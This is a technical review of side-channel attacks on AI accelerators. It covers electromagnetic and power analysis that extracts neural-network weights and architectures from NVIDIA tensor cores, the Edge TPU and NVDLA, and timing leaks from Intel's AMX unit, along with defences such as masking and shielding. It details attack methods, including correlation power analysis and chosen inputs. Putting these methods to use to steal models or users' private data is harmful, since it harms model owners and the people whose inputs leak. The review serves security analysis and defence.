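# New AI accelerators and the lag in their security testing: tensor cores, neuromorphic chips and photonic processors

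## The chips, the secrets they hold and how a side channel works

An AI accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, that speeds up the arithmetic of neural networks. As with any electronic circuit, its power use, faint radio emissions and running time can all vary with the numbers it processes. When such an effect reveals something secret about a computation, engineers call it a side channel. Security researchers have studied side channels since the 1990s, mostly on the small encryption chips in things like smart cards, and have had much less time to study AI hardware.

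*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey from the University of Tehran, says that "hardware innovation is advancing faster than security evaluation can keep pace". Its examples are tensor cores, neuromorphic chips and photonic processors, which it says reach the market before anyone fully understands their side channels. The claim is plausible, but the survey gives it only one sentence, without a citation. None of the six attacks it covers in detail targets any of these chips, and its list of future research covers other topics, such as transformers and watermarking. Because the three kinds of chip are very different, the claim has to be checked separately for each, starting with what the chip does.

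### Four ways to multiply and add

A neural network mostly repeats one operation: multiply an input by a weight, then add the product to a running total. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They normally stay fixed once the model is in use.) Engineers call this multiply-accumulate:

new total = weight × input + old total

With weights 3 and 5 and inputs 2 and 1, the running total goes from 0 to 6 to 11. Each final total feeds one artificial neuron. A layer can need thousands of these totals, and computing them together is matrix multiplication. Chips differ in where they hold the weights during this computation and in what does the adding.

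A matrix unit multiplies two small matrices in one instruction. NVIDIA describes its first tensor core as a circuit that computes D = A × B + C on 4-by-4 matrices, which takes 64 multiply-adds per clock cycle. The Tesla V100, the first GPU with tensor cores, had 640 of them. GPU threads run in groups of 32, called warps, and a whole warp uses several tensor cores at once to multiply 16-by-16 matrices. Google's TPU multiplies matrices with a systolic array, a grid of multiply-add cells that pass numbers to neighbouring cells every cycle. Intel's AMX puts a matrix unit inside the cores of an ordinary server processor. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) gives its peak rate as 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle. All of these are conventional digital logic. Weights move from memory into the unit, and results overwrite the previous contents of the registers.

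That travel is expensive. Fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory takes about 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for the arithmetic, according to Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. In-memory computing avoids the trip by multiplying inside the array that stores the weights. In a typical analog design, each memory cell holds its weight as an electrical conductance. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows, each cell passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents in a column add up on a shared wire. A converter then turns the summed current back into a digital number. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, point to these converters as an additional source of leakage. (Some products with similar names, such as Samsung's HBM-PIM, place ordinary digital multipliers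 next to the memory banks, so the analog part of this description does not apply to them.)

The neurons of a neuromorphic chip communicate by brief pulses called spikes. When a spike arrives, the receiving neuron adds the weight of that connection to its internal state. Once the state passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets. A simple spike is either present or absent, so the neuron can add the weight without multiplying it first, although Intel's Loihi 2 also allows graded spikes that carry a value. Loihi 2 has up to a million neurons and 120 million connections per chip. Each neuron keeps its state beside its weights and stays idle until a spike arrives. This saves energy, but it also ties the chip's activity closely to its input, which is worrying if the input is private.

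A photonic processor does part of its calculation with light. The usual building block is the Mach-Zehnder interferometer, which splits a beam in two, delays one half by a fraction of a wavelength and recombines them. The delay determines how much light leaves by each of two exits, so it can represent a weight. Voltages set the delays, often by warming the material slightly. A mesh of interferometers multiplies a set of light signals by a matrix. Other designs use microrings, tiny loops that each remove a chosen share of one colour of light. Precise tuning is slow, so both designs generally keep the weights fixed while processing many inputs, as *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) explains.

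An N-by-N mesh of one common type needs N² adjustable delays, according to *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025). A 128-by-128 core of that type would hold about 16,000 weights at a time, so a model with billions of weights would have to pass through it in pieces. Those pieces come from ordinary electronic memory, because no practical optical memory exists. One of the largest photonic processors to date, presented by S. R. Ahmed and colleagues in 2025, has four 128-by-128 cores stacked on electronic control chips. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) gives its electrical power as 78 watts. Even in this processor, much of the hardware is electronic, and the weights and inputs pass through it as electrical signals.

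These "emerging" chips are at different stages of commercial use. Tensor cores have been on sale since 2017, according to a release schedule reported by the technology site HEXUS, and Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs still bring in roughly 80% of accelerator revenue. Neuromorphic hardware ranges from BrainChip's Akida, which is sold for small devices, to research platforms like Loihi 2. Companies that set out to compute with light have mostly found buyers for optical links between chips instead. A missing security test would therefore concern more machines if it were for tensor cores, which are in the hardware that does most of the world's AI work today, than if it were for photonic processors, which few people own.

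### What an attacker can take, and from where

A model's architecture is the number, types and sizes of its layers. It has commercial value, and an attacker usually needs it before trying to extract finer details. The weights are worth more because, together with the architecture, they make a working copy of the model. Many developers adjust a public model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes only a small set of weights. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kraken* that a thief then needs only that set.

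Inputs are users' data, such as a medical scan or a typed question. An attacker who cannot reconstruct the scan may still learn how the model classified it. Lee and colleagues observe that for a diagnostic model, the category is itself health information.

Another secret is whether an example was in the training data. No memory cell stores this, so Kalyanapu and colleagues infer it from timing. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, and some networks stop computing early once they are confident. Stopping early changes how busy the matrix unit is, which affects timing. This leak might matter to a hospital patient or to a company in a copyright lawsuit over its training data.

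Which of these secrets an attacker can reach depends heavily on their access to the hardware. A co-tenant is another customer or program on the same hardware, with no physical access to the machine. In *GATEBLEED*, the attacker's program runs on the same processor core as the victim and times only its own AMX instructions. A program elsewhere on the same host may still be able to read the power meters that manufacturers expose to software. Their readings have revealed model architectures, but Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues doubt in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) that the resolution is high enough to reveal weights.

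Physical access gives much better measurements. The owner of a camera, drone or car may be the attacker, and can hold a probe over the chip for days. An antenna picks up a weaker signal, but the attacker doesn't have to touch the machine. Horvath and colleagues picked up leakage from a consumer GPU from up to 100 cm away, through glass.

### From a power trace to a secret weight

Transistors draw extra current when they switch, and which ones switch depends on the data. Overwriting 0000 with 1111 flips four bits, so it draws slightly more power than overwriting 1110 with 1111, which flips one. The changing currents also emit electromagnetic radiation, so a nearby probe can pick up much the same information.

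Timing reveals less on most accelerators. A processor that takes longer on some numbers than others leaks those numbers directly, but accelerators usually finish each operation in a fixed number of cycles. According to Lee and colleagues, an attacker therefore learns only coarse facts, such as how long a whole layer took. Power-saving features can make timing reveal more, as the AMX case shows.

A trace is one recording of power, radiation or timing during a computation. Sometimes an attacker can read the sequence of layers from a single trace by eye, because a convolution produces a long repetitive pattern and the function after it looks different. In *CSI Neural Network*, an early demonstration on small networks, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) also recovered the number of neurons and the weights from physical measurements. Recovering weights requires statistics, and the standard tool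 is correlation power analysis (CPA), which cryptographers first developed to extract keys.

CPA needs a leakage model, a rule that predicts the signal from the values the chip is processing. In practice, most attacks use one of two simple models. One is based on the Hamming weight, the number of 1-bits in a value, and the other on the Hamming distance, the number of bits that flip when a new value replaces an old one.

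Suppose a chip holds a secret weight that is either 3 or 5. An attacker feeds in 1, 2, 3 and 5, records the chip's power draw each time, and assumes that power draw rises with the number of 1-bits in the product of the input and the weight.

| Known input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product in binary if the weight is 3 | 11 | 110 | 1001 | 1111 |
| Number of 1-bits | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Product in binary if the weight is 5 | 101 | 1010 | 1111 | 11001 |
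| Number of 1-bits | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Measured power (arbitrary units) | 2.1 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The attacker then computes the ordinary correlation coefficient between each row of predictions and the measurements (1 means a perfect positive linear relation, 0 means no linear relation). The predictions for 3 correlate at about 0.13 and those for 5 at about 0.996, so the weight is 5. Correlation ignores scale and offset, so the attacker doesn't need to know how many milliwatts a bit draws.

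The inputs 1 and 2 did not help choose between the candidates in this toy example, because both candidates predict 2 for each of them. CPA needs varied data on real chips for the same reason. A candidate weight of 10 would also have tied exactly with 5, because doubling a binary number only appends a zero and leaves the count of 1-bits unchanged. A running total can break the tie. If the chip adds each product to a total of 1, the counts become 2, 3, 1, 3 for weight 5 and 3, 3, 5, 4 for weight 10. Qaiss and colleagues describe a similar problem in real networks. The first weight in each sum has no earlier total to help separate the candidates, and predictions for candidates a factor of two apart usually differ by at most one bit, which a little noise can hide.

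The attacker scales up mostly by repetition. They recover one weight, use it to work out the running total, attack the next weight, and continue through the layer and then into the one behind it. For each weight in 16-bit floating point, the attacker tests all of the roughly 35,000 possible values between −5 and 5 against the traces, compared with 256 possible values for a byte of an encryption key.

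### How weights differ from encryption keys

An encryption key is typically 128 or 256 bits long, while a large model has billions of weights. The cipher is also a public standard, so an attacker knows what to simulate, but networks vary in architecture and number format, which the attacker must find out first. Accelerators also run many multipliers in parallel, so a probe records their combined signal.

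Other differences help the attacker. An attacker must recover every bit of a key correctly, but a model with slightly wrong weights often works as well as the original. The chip also uses each weight many times. A convolution slides the same small set of weights across the entire image, so one trace contains many values that depend on the same secret.

Qaiss and colleagues tested in simulation how these differences balance out. They assumed an unrealistically well-informed attacker who knew the architecture and the exact bit count or bit-flip count for every running total. Under these conditions, fewer than ten traces are enough to recover the full key of AES, the standard cipher, but 150,000 were not enough to recover all the exact weights of a small image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights.

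Rounding is part of the reason. Between 8 and 16, 16-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0078 apart. If the running total is 8 and the next product is 0.002 under one candidate weight and 0.003 under another, the total stays at 8 both times, and an attacker cannot use the traces to tell the candidates apart. A classifier also discards information as it processes an input. A cipher scrambles its data until everything varies, but in a network that reduces photographs to ten labels, the data varies less and less in the deeper layers, and CPA depends on that variation.

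A copy can be dangerous without being exact, though. With only 5,000 noise-free traces, the attacker had a copy that matched the original's 84% accuracy. The rounding that hides small differences between weights also keeps those differences from hurting the copy's accuracy. VGG-11, a network with 11 layers to extract, took about 20,000 traces, and the attack depended on reuse. It failed when it always watched the same position in the image, and succeeded when it picked, for each weight, the position with the most varied inputs. Even 200,000 traces were not enough to extract ResNet-18, which has 21 layers. But stealing part of a network is still useful, since an attacker who has the first few layers needs much less data to train the rest.

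Noise affects the attack's success more than anything else. Qaiss and colleagues estimated a realistic noise level from BarraCUDA, an earlier electromagnetic attack on a small NVIDIA GPU by some of the same researchers. They first copied BarraCUDA's favourable setting, which used random weights and gave the attacker the correct values of all earlier weights. With 12.24 million traces, the simulated attacker recovered about 86% of the first layer correctly. They then switched to a trained model and made the attacker rely on its own earlier estimates, including the wrong ones. With the same noise level and number of traces, it recovered only 34% of the first layer and less than 2% of the second.

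That drop is a good reason to check whether any reported extraction used a trained model and whether the attacker had help with the earlier weights. It does not show that whole models are safe, since better attacks than one-weight-at-a-time CPA may exist. The simulations cover only floating-point models, and Qaiss and colleagues think integer weights, which many deployed models use, may be easier to extract.

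## Electromagnetic leakage from tensor cores and other matrix units

In March 2026, Horvath and colleagues reported in *Kraken* that they were the first to extract weights from code running on tensor cores. They recovered every weight in the first layer of a small network by placing a probe just above the chip of a small NVIDIA computer. They also detected a language model's weights in the radiation of a gaming graphics card, using an antenna one metre away. The close-range result is much stronger than the long-range one, and in both experiments the researchers gave themselves advantages that a thief might not have.

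Earlier attacks on GPU weights had targeted the general-purpose arithmetic units, which NVIDIA calls CUDA cores. The most important of these attacks, *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023), extracted weights from two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers used in devices like cameras and drones. CPA only works if the attacker knows how the chip builds up each running total, so the team first studied the machine code that NVIDIA's software generates. Then, on a board of their own, they compared traces for a fixed weight with traces for random ones to find when each weight leaks. Measuring took ten days on the older board and one day on the newer one. Aligning the traces took another day or two, and the analysis then took five or six minutes per weight.

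That left tensor cores untested, although large models do most of their matrix multiplication on them. There was also some reason to hope tensor cores would be harder to attack.

### Why parallel work can help the attacker

BarraCUDA's leakage model predicts the activity of a single GPU thread, so the activity of the other 31 threads in its warp and of everything else near the probe counts as noise. Tensor cores perform even more operations at once, which should make the signal from a single weight harder to isolate.

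The problem is that the threads in a warp do closely related work. In the first layer that Horvath and colleagues attacked, each tensor core instruction multiplies a 16-by-16 block of inputs by a 16-by-8 block of weights. Each column of weights belongs to a different kernel (a convolution's sliding set of weights), and each row of inputs comes from a different position in the image. The instruction therefore multiplies each weight by 16 inputs at once and updates 16 registers with totals that depend on that weight.

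An attacker who knows the inputs can predict all 16 changes for any candidate weight. The warp-level model simply adds them up:

predicted signal = HD(old total 1, new total 1) + … + HD(old total 16, new total 16)

Here HD is the Hamming distance, or number of flipped bits. For example, suppose two threads have inputs 3 and 5, and their totals start at zero. A weight of 3 produces totals of 9 and 15, which flips two and four bits, so the prediction is 6. A weight of 5 produces 15 and 25, which flips four and three bits, so the prediction is 7.

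If the 16 changes contributed equally to the signal and varied independently, predicting all of them would give a correlation four times as high as predicting one. The number of traces that CPA needs is roughly proportional to one over the square of the correlation, so the attacker would need about a sixteenth as many. The real gain is probably different, and the paper does not measure it directly, because the team did not report results for a one-thread model on the same traces.

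The instruction also writes 112 totals that depend on other kernels' weights and act as noise. But the attacker can reuse the same traces to target those weights too.

Using several moments in each trace brings a second gain. As the kernel slides across the image, later instructions use the same weight with new inputs. To combine two or three of these moments, the team added up the predictions, added up the measured samples and squared that second sum, then correlated the two results. They chose squaring because it worked best in their experiments. Cryptographers developed this technique, called a higher-order attack, to defeat masking, a defence that splits each secret into random parts. Here the team used it to extract more information from each trace of an unprotected chip.

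### Recovering a layer at close range

The team targeted a Jetson Orin Nano, whose chip has no metal lid over the silicon. Because silicon is transparent to infrared light, they could use infrared photographs of the structures inside to find the GPU's processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors. They placed the probe above or next to one quarter of a block, close to the registers that receive the tensor core's results. Their oscilloscope took 20 billion samples per second while the GPU ran at 920 MHz. A given warp does not always run in the same clock cycle, so they smoothed each trace over three to five cycles.

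The network had two convolutional layers, each with 32 kernels of 3-by-3 weights, stored as 8-bit integers. The team attacked the first layer and recovered all 288 of its weights. Every active processing block leaked, but a single block did not always leak every weight. An attacker may therefore have to measure in more than one place.

Combining three moments brought the correct value of one weight, the eighth in the first kernel, to key rank 0 soon after 10,000 traces, though this example may not be typical. For the simpler model, which uses one moment, even the latest version of the paper has two different averages, 300,000 traces in one sentence and 100,000 in the next.

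| | BarraCUDA on Jetson Nano | BarraCUDA on Orin Nano | Kraken on Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic unit | CUDA cores | CUDA cores | Tensor cores |
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer | 8-bit integer |
| GPU clock | 920 MHz | 625 MHz | 920 MHz |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 from two layers | 316 from one layer | 288 from one layer |
| Traces needed | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, 3 million at most | 300,000 or 100,000 on average with one moment; about 10,000 for one weight with three |

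In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues contrast their result with the "millions of traces" that BarraCUDA required. That figure fits the attack on the older Jetson Nano, but on the Orin Nano, with the same weight format as in the tensor core attack, BarraCUDA needed 300,000 traces on average. The warp-level model needed either the same number or a third as many, depending on which of the two new averages is right.

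Even matching the earlier number would have been an achievement, since the new target ran faster and did more in parallel. Some of the improvement may be due to the probe, however. BarraCUDA's results for the Orin Nano came from a probe next to capacitors near the chip, while the later team held a probe for higher frequencies over the silicon itself. Combining several moments looks like the bigger advance, but the evidence for it would be more convincing with an average over all 288 weights.

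The attack also depended on choosing the inputs. In this layer, every total that a tensor core writes to a register depends on four weights from the same kernel. Guessing four 8-bit weights together means testing about 4.3 billion combinations. The team avoided this by setting three of the four inputs to zero, so only one weight affected the total and they had 256 candidates to test. They suggest that an attacker could instead zero two inputs and recover the weights in pairs, testing 65,536 combinations per pair. They expect an attacker with no control over the inputs to need more traces and more computing.

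An attacker who owns the device can often feed it specially made images, but this gives direct control over only the first layer's inputs, because every later layer receives numbers that the network has computed. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues propose two ways around this for 8-bit models. The attacker could collect many more traces and keep those in which the right inputs happen to be zero. Zeros are fairly common because many networks replace negative values with zero. The attacker could also solve equations to find images that produce zeros in the right places. The team has not shown that this second method works in deeper layers, and it recovered only the first layer of the 8-bit model.

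All of this concerns the registers that receive finished results. A tensor core may also form intermediate sums that depend on fewer weights, and an attacker who could observe those might not need zeroed inputs. The *Kraken* researchers do not know exactly how the hardware forms these sums and left them for future work. The experiment shows that using tensor cores does not stop weights from leaking, but it provides little evidence of how much the tensor core's own circuits leak.

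### An antenna one metre away

For the long-range test, Horvath and colleagues used an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer card, running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. Removing the cooler to get a probe close to such a chip can overheat or damage it, so they used an antenna and a software-defined radio instead and left the card's circuit board unmodified.

The method works like AM radio. The chip's clock produces a steady signal, here at 2,565 MHz, whose strength varies slightly with the data the chip processes. The radio shifts a narrow band around this signal down to a low frequency and records only the changes in strength, so the attacker does not need an oscilloscope fast enough to follow the clock.

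An observer could easily count the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model generated, because each one produced a separate burst of activity. The card also took visibly longer when it processed more inputs together in a batch.

Weights were much harder to recover. The team first ran a statistical test, varying only one weight. With 300,000 traces, they found a difference, which shows that the weight influences the radiation. However, the test conditions were favourable because the batch contained 32 or 128 copies of the same input, so the chip repeated the same calculation many times in parallel.

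They then tried to recover individual weights with the antenna 100 cm from the chip, behind glass. They fed in 4,000 different inputs and averaged 500 recordings of each, which makes 2 million traces. They targeted one weight in each of three matrices in the model's first layer. Each total depends on eight weights, and they assumed that the attacker already knew the other seven. That left 5,106 candidates. (The paper gives the range of possible weight sizes as 10⁻¹⁰ to 1, which would contain about 8,500 values in this format. The smaller number fits a lower limit of one millionth.)

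The correct weights ranked 0, 4 and 11. A random ordering would put a given weight at rank 11 or better only about once in 425 attempts, so three such results are good evidence of leakage, unless the team picked them from many failures. Only the attack that reached rank 0 identified the weight. At 25 cm without glass, 1 million traces gave better results than 2 million did at the longer distance.

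The most important assumption is that the attacker knows the seven weights. If the attacker does not know them but can hold their combined contribution constant, the team estimates that the search grows to as many as 2⁴⁴ combinations, or about 18 trillion, for each weight. An attacker usually can't hold it constant in a language model, because the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers before the first layer, and a user can choose the words but not the individual numbers. The researchers therefore think an attack on a language model would have to target the separate multiplications inside the tensor cores, which they have not yet tested. They call the long-range attack a proof of concept and say it is not yet practical to exploit.

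It's also unclear whether this was strictly a "far-field" measurement. A standard formula puts the boundary of the far field at 2D²/λ, where D is the size of the radiating object and λ is the wavelength, about 12 cm here. For the 2.5 cm chip, the boundary is about 1 cm away. But the team notes that something other than the chip may be radiating. If it were a 25 cm section of the card, the boundary would be about 1 m away. The distinction matters for predicting how fast the signal fades with distance. For security, it matters more that some information about the weights got through a metre of air and a sheet of glass.

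### From single weights to a stolen model

At BarraCUDA's rate of six minutes per 16-bit weight, extracting a model with 5 million weights would take about 57 years on one GPU. Attackers could divide the work among many GPUs, and Horvath and colleagues think a well-funded company or a state could extract a full model of moderate size, though they lacked the computing power to try. Full extraction at this rate also requires the attack to keep working layer after layer, but in the simulations with a trained model, errors in earlier weights ruined the recovery of later ones.

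In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues reply that a thief may need only the weights that LoRA adds to a public model. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, a rank-8 LoRA adaptation has two thin matrices with 32,768 weights in total, compared with about 4.2 million in the full matrix. At six minutes per weight, extracting the LoRA weights would take about four and a half months on one GPU, or about a day and a half on a hundred.

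This makes the computation look manageable, but it doesn't show that the physical attack would be. The team did not extract any LoRA weights; the three targets in the long-range test were ordinary weights of the public model. An attacker would still face the fixed inputs of a language model and several unknown weights in each sum. Developers can also merge the adaptation into the original matrices before using the model, so that the chip never processes the two thin matrices separately. The argument is a good reason not to dismiss partial extraction, but someone needs to test it on an adapted model.

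Rounding weights to fewer bits may slightly help an attacker who is trying to steal them. A common method scales each block of weights so that the largest falls at the end of the available range. An attacker who knows the method and block size therefore knows that every block contains at least one extreme value, though not necessarily where it is.

### Evidence from other matrix units

Results from one accelerator may not apply to another. In *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) describe the field as highly dependent on the platform, with studies assuming different kinds of attacker. Most of the evidence from other commercial accelerators concerns a model's architecture.

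In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices that run models locally. Google does not publish the chip's internal design. The team found a strong signal at 500 MHz, inferred that it came from the chip's clock, and scanned the surface to find where the signal was strongest.

They then worked out the model one layer at a time. A layer has about 5,500 plausible combinations of settings, such as its type and the size and number of its filters. The attacker records each combination running on the device and looks for the best match with the beginning of the victim's trace. Once the first layer is known, the attacker builds it into the test models and repeats the process for the second. The order matters because a layer's signal also depends on the size of the data it receives from earlier layers. Covering every combination of just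 two layers in advance would require about 30 million recordings.

Across 18 real models, the average accuracy was 99.91%. The errors were small. In one model, for example, the attack identified a layer of 965 neurons as having 963. Each layer took about three hours, so the largest model, with 242 layers, would have taken about a month.

This is close to complete recovery of the architecture, with two qualifications. First, the attacker must be able to run their own models on the device, which is easy on a development board but may be impossible on a locked product. Second, many networks have branches that rejoin later, and the method by itself detects only where they join. Identifying which earlier layer feeds into an addition requires disabling parts of the victim's model, and even that failed for another common kind of join. In the accuracy tests, the team assumed that the attacker would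 guess these connections correctly.

Weights can also leak from accelerators other than GPUs. Kurian and colleagues did not try to recover weights themselves, but their review of earlier work includes one attack that recovered the weights of a network's first two layers from an AMD-Xilinx accelerator, which runs on a reprogrammable chip.

The Edge TPU can also leak its users' data. In *Leaking at the Edge* (2026), Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used the chip's electromagnetic radiation to reconstruct images it was processing. They combined measurements from a training phase with a neural network that generates images. Such a network can add realistic details that were not in the signal, so a sharp picture may overstate how much leaked. But even a rough reconstruction of a medical scan or a face could seriously breach someone's privacy.

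NVDLA is an accelerator design that NVIDIA has made public and built into its Jetson Xavier boards. Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay measured its power draw and timing in *AI Attacks AI* (2025). The design processes up to eight kernels at once, so a layer with 20 kernels produces three bursts of activity, for batches of 8, 8 and 4. The strength of the signal shows how many kernels are running in parallel, and larger kernels take longer. After training on traces from about 42 small models, the attack recovered the architecture of LeNet, a simple network for recognising digits, with more than 95% accuracy.

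Parallelism did not hide the architecture here either, because the number of parallel operations was visible in the trace. But the team tested the smallest version of NVDLA on a reprogrammable chip running at 50 MHz. A finished product such as the Jetson Xavier would run faster and have other circuits around it, so the accuracy could be quite different.

Extracting floating-point weights is another open problem, since the tensor core attack dealt with 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered a 32-bit floating-point weight exactly, but on a simple microcontroller rather than a matrix unit. They first recorded 50,000 traces with known weights to learn how power draw varies with the number of 1-bits in the product. They then searched for the unknown weight in stages, testing 40,001 evenly spaced candidates between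 −2 and 2, then a finer grid around the best six, and finally about 22,550 exact values.

The true weight was 1.43, and the best six candidates in the first stage included values close to a half, a quarter and an eighth of it, another instance of the factor-of-two problem. With enough traces, the small difference between such candidates was enough to identify the correct weight. The attack found the exact weight in 99% of trials with 171 traces, and in every trial with 263 or more.

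These numbers are a poor guide to how many traces an attack on a GPU would need. The microcontroller ran at 7.37 MHz and did its floating-point arithmetic in software, one operation at a time. Fillo and colleagues attacked a single weight, in the first multiplication of the network, and used the same board for learning and for the attack. Their result does show that the size of the 32-bit search is not a fundamental obstacle. A similar search might work on a tensor core if someone can get a clean enough signal from one multiplication.

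### Masking, shuffling and shielding

Masking breaks the link between a secret and the signal by splitting the secret into random parts. Suppose a chip works with 8-bit numbers that wrap around to 0 after 255, and the secret weight is 5. The chip can pick a random number, such as 205, and store the weight as 205 and 56, which add up to 261 and wrap around to 5. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, it multiplies each part separately and gets 615, which wraps around to 103, and 168. These add up to 271, which wraps around to 15, the right answer. With a new random number for each run, neither part by itself reveals anything about the weight.

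This would block basic CPA, at close range or at a distance, but not necessarily a higher-order attack that combines the signals from both parts. Combining them does make noise a much bigger problem, however. Masking also at least doubles the number of multiplications, a serious drawback on hardware that people buy for its speed. Floating-point numbers are harder to mask than integers because they round instead of wrapping around, so the parts may no longer add up exactly. The protection can also fail if the chip overwrites one part with the other in the same register, since the number of bits that flip can then depend on the secret.

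Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications in every run, so an attacker who looks at a fixed moment sees the target weight only some of the time. If a weight can appear in any of nine places, the correlation at each place falls to about a ninth, and the attack needs roughly 81 times as many traces. Adding up the signal from all nine places can reduce this to about nine times as many. Shuffling therefore mainly delays an attack. It requires less arithmetic than masking, but GPU libraries carefully order their operations for speed, and changing that order could slow them down.

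In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues suggest a way to make the attack harder on some 16-bit models with less overhead. Networks often add a constant, called a bias, at the end of each sum. If the chip added it at the start instead, the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which would raise the search from 16 bits to 32. This does not work for the 8-bit models they studied, because those store the bias in a different number format.

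Masking and shuffling within a layer do little to protect the architecture. The layers still run one after another and take different amounts of time, and the attacks on the Edge TPU and NVDLA use those patterns. Kurian and colleagues propose adding dummy operations at random points, changing the order of layers where possible, or running unrelated work at the same time. They also note that their attack finds the first layer by waiting for the signal to reach 80% of its maximum, so a burst of dummy work before that layer would cause a false detection. An attacker who noticed this could probably choose a different rule.

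Shielding encloses the electronics in metal to contain the radiation. Horvath and colleagues expect it to solve the long-range problem without masking or shuffling. It does far less against an attacker with the device on a workbench who can open the case, as the close-range attackers did when they removed coolers. Shielding only the chip might not be enough, since BarraCUDA worked with a probe next to capacitors in the Jetson Nano's power supply.

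Shielding and locked doors may be adequate against this kind of attack in a data centre, which can keep strangers away from its machines. When the BarraCUDA team reported its findings to NVIDIA, the company acknowledged them and recommended following guidelines to prevent physical access. That advice is not much help for a camera or drone that anyone can buy, so the manufacturer would have to protect the computation itself. The close-range attacks show that such protection is worth testing on tensor cores, but neither GPU team measured how well masking or shuffling works there or how much they slow the computation.

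## Timing leakage when programs share an accelerator

Locked doors and shielding don't help when the attacker is another customer of the same data centre. An operating system stops one program from reading another's memory, but it usually lets every program measure how long its own work takes. When two programs share hardware, the time one takes can depend on what the other is doing.

Apple's Neural Engine, the AI accelerator built into its chips, is a simple example because it handles one job at a time. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) describes a test on an M1 chip in which a program repeatedly ran a tiny matrix multiplication. Each call took about 153 microseconds when the program ran alone and about 355 when another program kept the engine busy. The first program can therefore detect when the second is using the engine and estimate how much of the time it does so. It can't read the second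 program's data or determine the size of individual operations.

An attacker can learn more if the hardware's timing depends on what a model does with a particular input, as it can with Intel's AMX matrix unit.

### How AMX reveals when a model used it

The processor saves energy by switching off parts of AMX when the unit is idle, a technique called power gating. Intel had not documented this behaviour, which Kalyanapu and colleagues found by timing a single AMX multiplication after pauses of different lengths. The multiplication took about 50 clock cycles when AMX had just been used. After longer pauses, the time rose in steps to about 600, 6,000, 9,000 and finally 20,000 cycles (roughly 10 microseconds). The processor's power draw also fell in steps, from 142.1 to 138.5 watts. The delays still appeared when the team fixed the processor's clock speed, turned off its ordinary sleep states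 or changed the numbers in the matrices.

The wake-up time therefore shows how recently someone used the unit, much as a warm engine shows that someone has just driven a car. The GATEBLEED attack uses this as follows:

1. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same processor core as the model. They send the model an input, such as a sentence that may have been in its training data.
2. The operating system makes the two programs take turns on the core while the model processes the input.
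3. During its turns, the attacker's program times an AMX multiplication of its own. A fast result means that the model has just used the unit, and a slow one means that the unit has had time to power down.
4. The attacker compares the numbers of fast and slow results. A larger share of fast results means that the model kept AMX busy for longer.

The program needs no special permissions, and the attacker doesn't need to see the model's answer or how confident it was.

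This matters most for models that do less work on some inputs than on others, such as early-exit networks, which stop once a prediction reaches a set confidence level. The usual defence is to pad shorter runs with instructions that do nothing, so that every answer takes equally long. This works against someone who times the answers, but the padding instructions don't use AMX, so the unit powers down while they run. In an example from a 2026 article by Kalyanapu and colleagues, five measurements during a full run each take 50 cycles. During a padded run of the same length, the first two each take 50 cycles and the last three each take 20,000.

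As a fix, the team suggests padding with real AMX multiplications, which could keep the unit powered on. The model would then use much of the energy that stopping early was supposed to save.

The team tested the attack on a six-layer network for recognising handwritten digits, which could stop after its second layer. Although stopping early took about as long as a full run, the attack distinguished the two with 99.72% accuracy over 20,000 trials. The 2026 article also reports 99% accuracy at identifying training examples on this network. That result is harder to interpret, because a good digit classifier is confident about many digits it has never seen and would stop early for those too.

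### What the results mean for ordinary models

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. They contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The choice depends on the text, so an attacker who learns which experts ran also learns something about the text.

Kalyanapu and colleagues built a small model with two experts and had the router choose one of them. One expert had 24 layers and the other had between 10 and 22. The longer expert kept AMX busy for longer, so the attack worked better when the experts differed more:

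| Difference in layers | 8 or more | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at identifying the expert | 100% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 82% | 69% | 46% |

An attacker guessing at random would be right about half the time, so the 46% accuracy at a gap of two layers is no evidence of a leak.

The paper says that its unequal experts mirror those of Mixtral, a well-known open model. But *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists experts of equal size within each model it describes: four of 12.6 million weights each in a compact version of Mixtral, and 64 of 8.65 million each in DeepSeek-V2 Lite. An expert in DeepSeek's model is also a small block within one layer, whereas each expert in the AMX test was a stack of at least ten layers. The 100% result is therefore weak evidence about models like these.

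The best-known result is 81% accuracy at membership inference on a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The two accounts of this experiment differ. The 2025 paper describes a 24-layer model that could stop after layer 12. The 2026 article describes a model with two experts, says that training examples went disproportionately to the smaller one, and calls the inequality deliberate. In both accounts, the model's design made AMX use differ between training examples and other inputs. Kalyanapu and colleagues call the transformer results "upper bounds under our routing function and noise floor".

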